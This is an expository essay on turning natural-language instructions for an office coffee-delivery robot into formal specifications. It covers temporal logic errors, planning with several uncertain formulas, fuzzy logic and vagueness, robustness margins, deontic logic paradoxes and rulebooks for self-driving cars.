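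An office robot, though, can ask the person who wants the coffee what she meant, and her answer settles the matter. This is a large advantage over the coders of a statute, who can't ask the legislature and for whom even one legislator's answer wouldn't bind a court. The robot's mistakes also tend to do less harm, since cold coffee is less serious than a wrongly refused bankruptcy. So the legal experiments give good evidence that competent people write different rules from the same words without noticing. They give much less evidence about how often this would remain a problem after a short conversation with the speaker, because none of them tested that.

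### Mistakes in reading and writing temporal logic

Two people who agree on what an instruction means may still write different formulas because one of them makes a mistake in the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) studied how students and researchers understand LTL, using three written surveys and a round of think-aloud sessions over two years. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is what people have to do when they write a specification.

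A common mistake is to leave out "always". Take the instruction "whenever Dana is on the telephone, be quiet". The right formula is:

□(*on-phone* → *quiet*)

Without the □, the formula applies only to the first step. If Dana's telephone rings a minute later, the formula does not require the robot to be quiet. The English word "whenever" covers the whole morning, and people seem to expect the formula to do so without the □.

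People misread "until" in two ways. Some forget that its second part must eventually come true, as in the earlier example of Dana's endless call. Others think the first part must become false when the second becomes true. They would read *quiet* U *delivered* as an order to become noisy once the coffee arrives, but the formula allows the robot to stay quiet. Researchers who work with formal methods made errors similar to those of students, so an introductory course is unlikely to prevent them all.

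A second person could check the formula, but people are bad at this too. In *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, using signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can refer to measurements and exact times. Participants saw rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag and judged whether the rules would keep it safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve what they saw, so they did worse on faulty specifications, which are the ones a safety check needs to catch. People familiar with formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

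In a 2024 follow-up, some participants practised actively while they learned, and some of those also got feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between those who had this help and those who didn't. Both studies used a game and fairly short training, so a professional who reads such formulas every day might do better. But the results count against checking a formula by asking the speaker whether it says what they meant, because a person who can't read it reliably will often say yes even when it's wrong.

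### Using only determinate rules

One response is to formalise only instructions that need little interpretation, and leave decisions that call for more judgement to people. Harry Surden, a law professor, argues that some laws have more predictable results than others, and that a computer can model a law when officials have little freedom to reach different conclusions. His example is personal income tax, as Escher and colleagues explain.

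Governments already do this to some extent. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. Its designers wanted programs to follow the law clause by clause, so that they reach the same result in the same way. This should make it easier to find the code for each clause and see where the two differ.

But a determinate rule is not enough, since 13 of the 15 teams in the bankruptcy experiment got the determinate part wrong. Determinate rules can also be hard to recognise beforehand. A speed limit looks determinate, but less so when someone has to apply it to 30 readings. Robohub reports that Surden himself, at the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, said tax software involves many judgements and design decisions that the US tax authority accepts largely without question.

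In the office, this approach would mean giving the robot only instructions such as "put the cup on the desk in room 214 by 9:55, and don't open a closed door". That could work well for a daily delivery. For a new task, the speaker would have to work out which doors and times matter before she asks, which could take almost as long as fetching the coffee herself.

### Writing the words and the code together

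Another response, and one aim of a movement called *rules as code*, is to write the rule in ordinary language and in code at the same time. If a programmer had worked with the people who drafted the speed limit and asked whether 30 readings make one offence or 30, the drafters could have added a sentence to the law that answered the question. A programmer who asks once the law is in force has to guess.

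However, the drafters may not want to answer every question. Words such as "reasonable" let courts deal with cases nobody foresaw, which is an advantage if open texture is unavoidable. A team that writes code alongside the text will feel pressure to replace such words with strict categories, as the law students did with the poverty line. The team can instead leave a term undefined and have the program hand those cases to a person, but it then has to decide who that person is and what happens until they reply.

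For a spoken instruction, the equivalent is for the robot to describe its interpretation before it leaves. "If your meeting moves to 9:30, should the coffee come earlier?" takes the speaker two seconds to answer, and she doesn't have to read a formula. The robot can ask only about differences it has found, though, and it can't ask about all of them without disturbing the speaker. (Language models can now propose readings and questions of this kind, but someone still has to check their translations.)

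### Planning with several formulas at once

The robot can also act without choosing a single formula. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) gives the robot a list of LTL formulas, each with a probability that it is the one the person meant. A plan may satisfy some of these formulas and break others, so the designer has to decide how to judge plans, and the paper proposes four criteria for doing so.

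Suppose it is 9:55 and Dana is on a call that will last until after ten. The robot has three ideas about what matters:

- The coffee must arrive before ten, whatever else happens (probability 0.40).
- The robot must not enter an office during a call (0.35).
- The robot must not use the corridor before ten (0.25).

Delivering now through the corridor satisfies the first formula and breaks the other two. Waiting until after ten does the opposite. Each formula counts as +1 if the robot satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't.

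| Criterion | What the score counts | Deliver now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | only the most probable formula | 1 | −1 | deliver |
| Maximum coverage | every formula equally | −1 | 1 | wait |
| Minimum regret | every formula, weighted by its probability | −0.20 | 0.20 | wait |
| Chance constrained | the same, without the least probable formulas | 0.05 | −0.05 | deliver |

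Under the chance-constrained criterion, the designer chooses an acceptable risk of ignoring the right formula, here 30%. The robot selects formulas from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least 70%. The first two add up to 75%, so it drops the one about the corridor.

Maximum coverage and minimum regret can also disagree. If the probabilities were 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, minimum regret would favour delivering now, with a score of 0.10 against −0.10 for waiting, while maximum coverage would still favour waiting. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, since the aim is then to satisfy as many as possible. They consider minimum regret the natural choice when the agent has inferred the formulas from watching people. The other two criteria ignore some formulas, which saves computing time.

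A program can turn any of these criteria into an ordinary MDP by combining the machines for the separate formulas into one reward machine. In the worst case, the combined machine grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but many combinations of states can't occur. In one example with two formulas, only 5 of the 12 combinations were reachable.

In a test of the method, a robot arm had to set a table with eight objects. Three of them form a stack, so the dinner plate has to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The other five can go down at any time, which leaves 6,720 correct orders. A separate program had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 human demonstrations, and the correct formula was only the fourth most probable.

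The table gives the results of 20,000 simulated attempts for each criterion:

| Criterion | Formulas used | Attempts that broke the rule | Different orders tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Choosing the most probable formula failed about half the time, because that formula lacked one of the ordering requirements. The real arm broke the rule in 8 of 20 attempts with this criterion and in none with the others. Keeping two more formulas nearly eliminated the failures, presumably because they contained the missing requirement, even though none of the three formulas was correct. Minimum regret was the safest criterion but used the fewest orders, because it avoided many correct ones that some improbable formula ruled out.

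These results are encouraging for ambiguity, where someone can list the possible readings. But they depend on a good list, and the table-setting program had 30 demonstrations to build one from, while the office robot has only a single sentence. If nobody has put "unless there is a fire" into any of the robot's formulas, the exception has no effect under any of the four criteria, and the robot will wait outside Dana's door even when the kitchen is on fire.

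## Can degrees of truth be encoded?

A designer can encode degrees of truth by giving a statement such as "the coffee is hot" a number between 0 and 1 instead of "true" or "false". Computers handle such numbers easily. Choosing the numbers and a rule for combining them is harder, because different reasonable choices can lead a robot to bring different cups of coffee.

"Hot" is *vague* because it has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases, with no obvious lines between them. Unlike open texture, vagueness is a problem with every cup of coffee, because each one becomes a borderline case as it cools.

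### A tenth of a degree at a time

Consider this argument:

1. Coffee at 80°C is hot.
2. If coffee at some temperature is hot, coffee a tenth of a degree cooler is hot too.
3. So coffee at 20°C is hot.

Getting from 80°C to 20°C takes 600 steps of a tenth of a degree. Nobody can taste a difference that small, so the second premise seems true, yet the conclusion is plainly false. This is the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that it is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The argument also works in reverse. Coffee at 20°C isn't hot, and warming it by a tenth of a degree never makes it hot, so coffee at 80°C isn't hot either.

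A designer who writes "at least 60°C" rejects the second premise at exactly one step, between 60.0°C, which counts as hot, and 59.9°C, which doesn't. Nothing about coffee or the meaning of "hot" makes 60 a better cutoff than 61. A solver then scores a cup at 59.9°C the same as iced coffee, and a cup at 80°C the same as one at 60°C. The threshold is fine if Dana says she wants at least 60°C, but if she only says "hot", the designer has replaced her request with a different one.

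### Degree of truth and probability

Suppose the robot can take one of two flasks. A thermometer shows that the coffee in one is at 62°C. The other is sealed, and its coffee has a 40% chance of being at 80°C and a 60% chance of being at 50°C. Someone might write 0.4 for "hot" in both cases, but for different reasons. Opening the sealed flask would settle whether its coffee is hot. The robot already knows the temperature in the other flask, so a better thermometer wouldn't settle whether that coffee counts as hot.

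If the robot always takes the sealed flask, Dana gets hot coffee on two mornings in five and lukewarm coffee on the rest. If it always takes the other flask, her coffee is the same middling temperature every day. The difference matters to her, but a specification that records only "0.4" can't express a preference between them.

### Fuzzy sets and the word "and"

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, introduced the standard way to write down such degrees. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines a *fuzzy set* as a class in which each object has a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh gave 5 a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2 and 100 a grade of 0.95. He called such an assignment of grades "precise, albeit subjective", and stressed that it has nothing to do with statistics.

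*Fuzzy logic* treats these grades as degrees of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, it also assumes that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Zadeh's rules for sets become:

- "not A" has degree 1 − *a*
- "A and B" has the smaller of *a* and *b*
- "A or B" has the larger of *a* and *b*

Zadeh also defined a product, *a* × *b*, which many later systems use for "and".

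Let "hot" rise in a straight line from 0 at 50°C to 1 at 80°C, so that coffee at 62°C scores 12/30 = 0.4. Let "on time" fall from 1 at 9:50 to 0 at 10:00, since Dana needs a few minutes to drink the coffee. The robot can deliver a cup now, or wait for a fresher pot:

| Delivery | Temperature | Arrival | Hot | On time | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62°C | 9:53 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
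| Y | 65°C | 9:55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The robot chooses Y under the minimum and X under the product. The designer has to pick one of these meanings of "and", and Dana's instruction gives no reason to prefer either.

Both have odd consequences. Under the minimum, as with fuzzy constraints, only the worst score counts, so the robot gains nothing by bringing the 62°C coffee at 9:50 instead of 9:53. Under the product, long lists of requirements get low scores, so ten requirements that are each 0.9 true score only 0.35 together. Repeating a requirement also lowers the score. At 62°C, "hot and hot" scores 0.16 rather than 0.4.

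The choice also depends on the curve for "hot". If it rises from 45°C to 75°C instead, X scores 0.57 for heat and Y scores 0.67. The minimum is now 0.57 for X and 0.50 for Y, so the robot chooses X under either rule.

### Asking people for the numbers

A designer could base the curve on how people use the word. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) studied how people use "vehicle", which matters for legal rules like the ban on vehicles in a park. Most of its experiments asked people to say yes or no to whether various things are vehicles. About 90% accepted a golf cart, but people split roughly evenly over a canoe. The split was similar among ordinary people, law students and 96 American judges, so legal training doesn't seem to make the word more exact. About 5% of people denied that a car is a vehicle, perhaps because they weren't paying attention.

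When people split evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, with nobody thinking it is half a vehicle. The split therefore doesn't show that a canoe is a vehicle to degree 0.5. To find out what individuals think, one has to let them give graded answers.

In one experiment, Tobia asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each of ten things was "technically" a vehicle, and that it was a "prototypical" one. The average "technical" ratings correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the shares of people who had answered yes in an earlier experiment. This suggests that a share of yes answers can be used in place of a graded judgement, though the experiment covered only ten things. The "prototypical" ratings correlated less well with those shares (0.72), so the designer would have to choose between the two scales. Tobia suggests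 that the wording of a rule can settle which one to use. A ban on "any and all vehicles" may well include bicycles, but a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" more plausibly covers only typical vehicles.

Turning degrees back into a yes or no requires a cutoff, and Tobia compared three. He tested how well two tools that judges use, dictionary definitions and data about which words appear near each other in print, reproduce people's ordinary judgements. Participants received a definition or usage data for an invented word, "ailac", which secretly stood for "vehicle", and decided which things were ailacs. The table shows how often the judges' answers were wrong.

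| Share of yes answers needed to count as a vehicle | Errors with dictionary | Errors with usage data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| 75% | 43.3% | 22.8% |
| 90% | 50.8% | 20.5% |

The two tools look equally good at the lowest cutoff, but at the highest cutoff the dictionary makes more than twice as many errors as the other tool. The judges' answers are the same in every row.

### Fuzzy control

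Fuzzy logic had its greatest success in controlling machines. Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*, recounts that in fuzzy logic's first decade nobody expected it to succeed in technology. This changed when Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian tried to build a controller that would learn to run a small steam engine. Learning from nothing failed because the engine ran out of water before the controller could learn. They therefore used fuzzy logic to translate a human operator's verbal rules into a starting strategy. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999) reports that these rules worked far better than expected, even without learning.

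A heater under the robot's tray can illustrate the idea with two rules:

- If the coffee is cool, run the heater at 100%.
- If the coffee is hot, run it at 10%.

At 62°C the coffee is hot to degree 0.4 and cool to degree 0.6. The controller applies both rules and averages their outputs, weighted by degree: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64%. At 61°C the result is 67%. The heater adjusts smoothly, while a rule with one threshold would keep switching it between high and low. This averaging method comes from Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno; Mamdani and Assilian combined their rules in a more complicated way. Since 1987, a fuzzy controller has driven trains in Sendai, Japan, where it balances aims such as comfort, stopping in the right place and saving energy.

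Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, doubted that fuzzy logic explained the controllers' success. He pointed out that they usually had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20, and that no rule used another rule's conclusion. He also noted that the rules linked sensor readings directly to settings, and that engineers or learning programs tuned the numbers until the machine worked well. In his view, any rule-based system with adjustable numbers would have done as well. Hamid Berenji, who built such controllers at NASA, replied that fuzzy controllers need so few rules because a fuzzy word like "hot" covers many temperatures and lets the controller interpolate between rules.

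B. Chandrasekaran noted that a program's formalism may contribute little to its success. When researchers replaced MYCIN's certainty factors with coarser ones, the program solved the same cases just as well.

Whoever is right, the tuning limits what these successes show about specification. An engineer who sees a steam engine run too fast can adjust the curve for "fast" and try again, because the engine's speed is a measure of success independent of the curve. For a new instruction to an office robot, the degrees themselves are supposed to define success, and nobody has yet had a chance to correct them.

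### Elkan's two-value argument

Elkan also argued that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary logic. In addition to Zadeh's three rules, he assumed that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. He then considered two ways to write "if A, then B":

- not (A and not B)
- B, or (not A and not B)

In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" are equivalent, since both are false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose A has degree 0.2 and B has degree 0.4. Then "A and not B" has degree min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2, so the first formula has degree 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. "Not A and not B" has degree min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, so the second formula has degree max(0.4, 0.6) = 0.6.

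If equivalent statements must have equal degrees, 0.2 and 0.4 can't both occur. Elkan applies the same reasoning to other versions of the conditional and concludes that B must have the same degree as A or as "not A". So if even one statement is completely false, such as "iced coffee is hot", every statement must have degree 0 or 1.

Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets replied that nobody who understands fuzzy logic assumes that all the equivalences of ordinary logic hold in it. They pointed out that the second version is equivalent under Zadeh's rules to "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". "B or not B" is always true in ordinary logic, but has degree only 0.6 here. George Klir and Bo Yuan added that imposing extra requirements can make any system collapse. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called Elkan's result an "almost obvious fact".

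These replies defeat the claim that fuzzy logic is inconsistent, but two designers can still write the same conditional in two forms and get different truth values, 0.8 and 0.6. A program that simplifies formulas by the rules of classical logic can also change the task without warning. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, also rejects the paradox but holds that supporters of fuzzy logic still need to justify using it to model vagueness.

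### Hot and not hot

Under the minimum rule, coffee at 62°C is "hot and not hot" to degree 0.4. Dubois, Prade and Smets accept such results as natural for gradual properties, since a man of medium height, for example, is neither completely tall nor completely not tall. But the philosopher Kit Fine argued in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) that a contradiction is false even in a borderline case. He also held that borderline statements have logical connections that degrees don't capture. Suppose one cup is at 62°C and another at 64°C. "The cooler cup is hot and the hotter one isn't" should be plainly false, yet the minimum rule gives it degree 0.4.

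Changing the rule for "and" doesn't help. At 65°C, "hot" and "not hot" both have degree 0.5. "Hot and hot" should then also have degree 0.5, since it only repeats itself, while "hot and not hot" should have degree 0. But a rule that uses only the two degrees receives 0.5 and 0.5 both times, so it has to give the same answer:

| Rule for "and" | "Hot and hot" | "Hot and not hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
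| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 |

Therefore, if both of Fine's verdicts are correct, the degrees of truth of a sentence's parts do not determine the degree of truth of the whole.

Another objection is *higher-order vagueness*. The curve for "hot" replaces one sharp line with two, at 50°C, where coffee starts to be slightly hot, and at 80°C, where it becomes completely hot. "Completely hot" seems as vague as "hot", so these lines look arbitrary too. This matters less to an engineer than the original problem, because cooling from 80.0°C to 79.9°C lowers the score by only about 0.003, while crossing a sharp threshold turns success into failure. A difference of 0.003 can still decide between two nearly equal deliveries.

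### What other theories would have the robot do

In Fine's own theory, *supervaluationism*, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose any threshold from 55°C to 70°C is an acceptable reading of "hot". "The coffee is hot" is then true at 75°C, false at 50°C and neither at 62°C. "Hot and not hot" is false on every reading, so it is false even at 62°C. The second premise of the sorites is also false, because every reading has a cutoff somewhere, though not always in the same place.

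A robot that follows this theory would bring coffee at 70°C or above if it could, since nobody could reasonably deny that such coffee is hot. If the only coffee is at 62°C, the theory doesn't settle whether to bring it, so the robot should ask.

Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends *epistemicism*, the view that "hot" has a sharp threshold but nobody can know where it is. Usage fixes the threshold, and a slight change in usage would move it, so people can be sure only about temperatures some distance from it. Ordinary logic then applies unchanged. It seems hard to believe that one tenth of a degree separates hot coffee from coffee that isn't hot, but the theory explains why nobody can find the threshold.

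A borderline case would then be a kind of risk for the robot. The robot should leave a wide margin when a mistake would be serious, but it can take a chance otherwise. Dana can't tell the robot where the threshold is, but she can say whether she would like this cup.

Dorothy Edgington keeps degrees of truth, which she calls *verities*, but has them follow the rules of probability. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A times the verity B would have if A were definitely true. If coffee at 62°C were definitely hot, "not hot" would have verity 0, so "hot and not hot" also has verity 0. "Hot and hot" has verity 0.4, the same as "hot" alone.

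Her approach also shows where the sorites goes wrong. With the curve from 50°C to 80°C, each of the 300 steps in that range falls short of complete truth by only 1/300, but the shortfalls add up to 1, enough to make the conclusion completely false.

A robot could use verities much as it uses probabilities, multiplying each one by how much its statement matters. If heat and punctuality don't affect each other, "hot and on time" has verity 0.28 for delivery X and 0.25 for Y, so the robot chooses X. This justifies the product rule in such cases without applying it everywhere. The designer still has to supply the curve and ask whether Dana values a half-hot cup half as much as a hot one.

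### Measuring how far a run is from failure

Engineers who use temporal logic often keep a sharp threshold but measure how far the robot is from it. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed this approach in 2009 by asking how much a sequence of measurements could change before the formula's truth value changed. In 2010 Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler applied it to signal temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to measurements.

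Their method computes a *robustness* value, a margin that is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails:

- For "the temperature is above 60°C", the margin is the temperature minus 60.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller margin, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" the largest.

Coffee at 62°C has a margin of +2 for "above 60°C" and −2 for "not above 60°C". The conjunction of the two takes the smaller margin, −2, so the contradiction is false, as Fine wanted. Zadeh also used the minimum, but here the sign of the margin still separates true from false. Donzé and Maler also define margins in time, so coffee that arrives at 9:57 meets a ten o'clock deadline with a margin of three minutes.

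Suppose the robot must keep its noise below 50 decibels throughout a five-minute trip, and takes one reading each minute:

| Trip | Readings in decibels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49, 49, 49, 49, 49 | +1 |
| B | 30, 30, 52, 30, 30 | −2 |
| C | 52, 52, 52, 52, 52 | −2 |

Trip A would satisfy the formula even if every reading were half a decibel too low. A solver that maximises the margin will look for quieter trips than A, while one that only checks the formula can stop at A. The exact limit also matters less when maximising the margin, because lowering it to 45 decibels takes 5 off every margin but doesn't change which trips are best.

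The minimum reflects only the worst moment. Trip B is too loud for one minute and trip C for five, yet they get the same score. If the robot made four of the five minutes of trip C silent, the score wouldn't improve, which is a problem for an agent that learns by making small changes. Some later versions use averages, so trip B scores better than trip C, but the designer then has to choose which average.

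When requirements are combined, the robot's choice can also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the coffee must be above 60°C and the noise below 50 decibels, and each route's score is the smaller of its two margins. One route delivers coffee at 63°C with at most 46 decibels of noise, so its margins are 3 and 4 and its score is 3. Another delivers coffee at 65°C with at most 46.5 decibels, so its margins are 5 and 3.5 and its score is 3.5. The robot takes the second route. If the designer measures the temperature in Fahrenheit instead, the temperature margins become 5.4 and 9. The first route now scores 4 and the second still scores 3.5, so the robot takes the first. The designer can prevent this by dividing each margin by a typical range, but choosing the ranges means deciding how many degrees of warmth count as much as one decibel of quiet.

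## What can an agent do when its instructions conflict?

An agent with conflicting instructions can rank them, weigh them against each other or ask someone which matters more. Whichever it does, it needs a language in which two instructions can conflict without making the others unusable, which ordinary logic doesn't allow.

Some instructions always contradict each other. "Bring Dana a coffee" and "bring Dana nothing" conflict every morning, and a program can detect this without knowing anything about the office. Other instructions conflict only in some situations. "Arrive before ten" and "keep out of the corridor while people are working there" are compatible on most mornings, but they conflict when the corridor is occupied and the meeting is near, as in the departure-time problem that had no solution. A program can find this conflict in advance only if it considers that situation. Conflicts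 can also arise because two people want different things. Suppose Dana tells the robot to come in whenever the coffee is ready, and the office manager tells it never to interrupt a call. Each instruction makes sense alone, but if the coffee is ready during a call, the robot has to know whose instruction takes priority.

### How one contradiction spoils a specification

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a specification contains both *enter* and ¬*enter*. From *enter*, it follows that the robot enters or pours the coffee on the carpet. Since it doesn't enter, it must pour the coffee on the carpet. The same argument works for any other sentence, so a theorem prover could produce a valid proof for any plan.

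The specification could instead say what the robot *ought* to do. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, took its modern form in a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. It writes O*A* for "*A* is obligatory". The standard version includes these principles:

- *Inheritance*: if *B* follows logically from *A*, then O*B* follows from O*A*.
- *Aggregation*: O*A* and O*B* together give O(*A* ∧ *B*).
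- *Consistency*: O*A* and O¬*A* are never both true.

At 9:55, with Dana on the telephone, the robot ought to enter because of the deadline and ought not to enter because of the call. The first two principles are enough for trouble:

1. O*enter*
2. O¬*enter*
3. O(*enter* ∧ ¬*enter*), by aggregation
4. *spill* follows logically from *enter* ∧ ¬*enter*, as everything does
5. O*spill*, by inheritance

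*Spill* could stand for any act, so every act is obligatory, including pouring the coffee on the carpet. The consistency principle doesn't help, because it makes lines 1 and 2 contradict each other outright, but the robot has still received both instructions.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected aggregation in 1965. On his view, someone can be bound to do each of two things without being bound to do both. This blocks line 3, but it also blocks inferences the robot needs. The robot should be able to conclude from "deliver the coffee" and "make no noise" that it must deliver the coffee without making noise.

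### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Roderick Chisholm found a different problem in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The office has a version too:

1. The robot ought not to disturb Dana.
2. It ought to be that if the robot doesn't disturb her, it doesn't apologise.
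3. If the robot disturbs her, it ought to apologise.
4. The robot disturbs her.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. If *d* stands for disturbing and *a* for apologising, a natural translation is O¬*d*, O(¬*d* → ¬*a*), *d* → O*a* and *d*. The first two imply O¬*a*, and the last two imply O*a*. The robot therefore both ought to apologise and ought not to, so by the derivation above it ought to do everything.

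Translating the third sentence as O(*d* → *a*), to match the second, avoids the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from O¬*d*, because "not *d*" implies "if *d*, then anything". O¬*d* also implies that it ought to be that if the robot disturbs Dana, it plays the trumpet. Translating the second sentence as ¬*d* → O¬*a* has a similar problem. It then follows from the fourth sentence, because a conditional with a false condition is true.

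The problem arises because, in the standard theory, O marks an act as obligatory if the agent does it in every ideal situation. The robot never disturbs Dana in an ideal situation, so these situations don't show how it should make up for disturbing her. An office robot needs many duties to make up for its mistakes, because it will sometimes be late, spill coffee or knock at the wrong moment.

### Defeasible rules

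The earlier fire rule, which overrides "don't disturb anyone", suggests a repair. John Horty developed a general account of obligation from such rules in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Each rule is a *default*, which gives a reason that a stronger reason can defeat. For the coffee, there are two:

- *r*₁: the meeting is near ⇒ enter
- *r*₂: Dana is on the telephone ⇒ stay out

If *r*₂ is stronger, the robot ought to stay out. If neither is stronger, the robot can coherently follow either rule but not both. Horty describes two ways to turn this into obligations. On the first, the robot ought to enter and also ought to stay out, so it faces a dilemma. On the second, it ought only to do what both choices have in common, which here is "enter or stay out". The robot has no obligation to spill the coffee on either account, because no rule supports doing so. Horty also allows defaults about priorities,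 such as "if the meeting is with a client, *r*₁ is stronger than *r*₂".

*An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) encodes laws in a related system, *defeasible deontic logic*. One rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights, and another permits them where a sign allows them. The permission cancels the prohibition there without obliging anyone to turn. When two applicable rules oppose each other and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows. This keeps the conflict from affecting unrelated conclusions, but it doesn't settle what the robot outside Dana's door should do.

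The system also has an operator, ⊗, for duties like Chisholm's. ¬*disturb* ⊗ *apologise* means that the robot must not disturb Dana, and that if it breaks this duty, it must apologise. A weaker rule can forbid apologies. If the robot doesn't disturb Dana, only the weaker rule applies to apologies. If it does, the stronger rule overrides the weaker one, which resolves the puzzle.

Cristani and colleagues apply the operator to Italy's law on homicide. The duty is to avoid causing death, and the fallback for violating it is at least 21 years in prison. Stronger rules replace this with life imprisonment for poisoning or premeditation. In their test case, Mario poisons the brother who has mistreated him for years, and the program derives that he must go to prison for life. The published encoding includes the mistreatment as a fact, but none of the rules shown uses it.

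Priorities can also keep a fallback from coming into force. A designer might write "deliver before ten ⊗ deliver after the call" and give the telephone rule priority over it. When Dana is on the telephone, that rule defeats the duty to deliver before ten. Under the paper's definitions, a duty that isn't in force can't be broken, so the fallback never comes into force and Dana gets no coffee. The designer needs a separate rule for delivery after a call.

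### Rulebooks for automated driving

A defeasible rule either wins or loses, but a robot that has to break a rule can break it more or less badly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method that accounts for how badly a rule is broken, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A *rule* scores each possible outcome 0 if it complies and higher the worse the violation. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities, some of which the designer may leave open. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

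How a rule scores violations matters most when a violation is unavoidable. If a speeding rule gives 1 for any speed above the limit and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which gives a car a reason to brake even when it can't avoid a crash. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car can always look for the least bad option.

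In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. If there is an oncoming vehicle, the car would crash either way. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Someone might reasonably object to putting fault first, especially if the obstacle were a person. The rulebook makes this choice visible, and Censi and colleagues think national regulations based on public discussion should ideally settle such priorities.

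Designers can start with an incomplete rulebook and refine it by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A rule added anywhere else can reverse one. If the designer of the office robot forgets about fires and adds a rule for them later, that rule has to go near the top, where it can reverse existing preferences.

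If every rule has a definite place in the ranking, the order is *lexicographic*. The agent compares two outcomes on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. *Minimum-violation planning* searches for the best plan under such an order. In a 2013 version, Jana Tumova, Emilio Frazzoli and colleagues measured the violation of a safety rule by how much time would have to be cut from a run for the rest of the run to comply. A robot that spends 20 seconds in a forbidden corridor scores 20. The planner totals the scores for each rule along each path and compares the totals lexicographically. Adding the same step to two paths never changes which is better, so an ordinary shortest-path search still finds the best plan.

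### What strict orders and weights cost

Suppose the robot has a cup of coffee for Dana and three options. A weighted sum charges 1 point for each minute after ten and *w* points for each second of disturbance:

| Option | Disturbance | Lateness | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor now | 2 seconds | 0 minutes | 2 | 20 |
| detour | 1 second | 5 minutes | 6 | 15 |
| wait until the office is empty | 0 seconds | 480 minutes | 480 | 480 |

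If a strict order puts avoiding disturbance first, the robot waits until six in the evening to bring the coffee, to spare someone one second of distraction. If the order puts avoiding lateness first, the robot takes the corridor, even if this disturbs someone for two hours. The weighted sum gives more sensible results here. The corridor is best when *w* is 1, and the detour is best when *w* is 10.

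But under a weighted sum, enough convenience can justify any violation. With *w* = 10, interrupting a job interview for a minute carries a penalty of 600 points. If the interruption gets 700 employees their coffee one minute earlier each, interrupting gives the better total. Raising *w* to 1,000 only moves the threshold to just over 60,000 employees.

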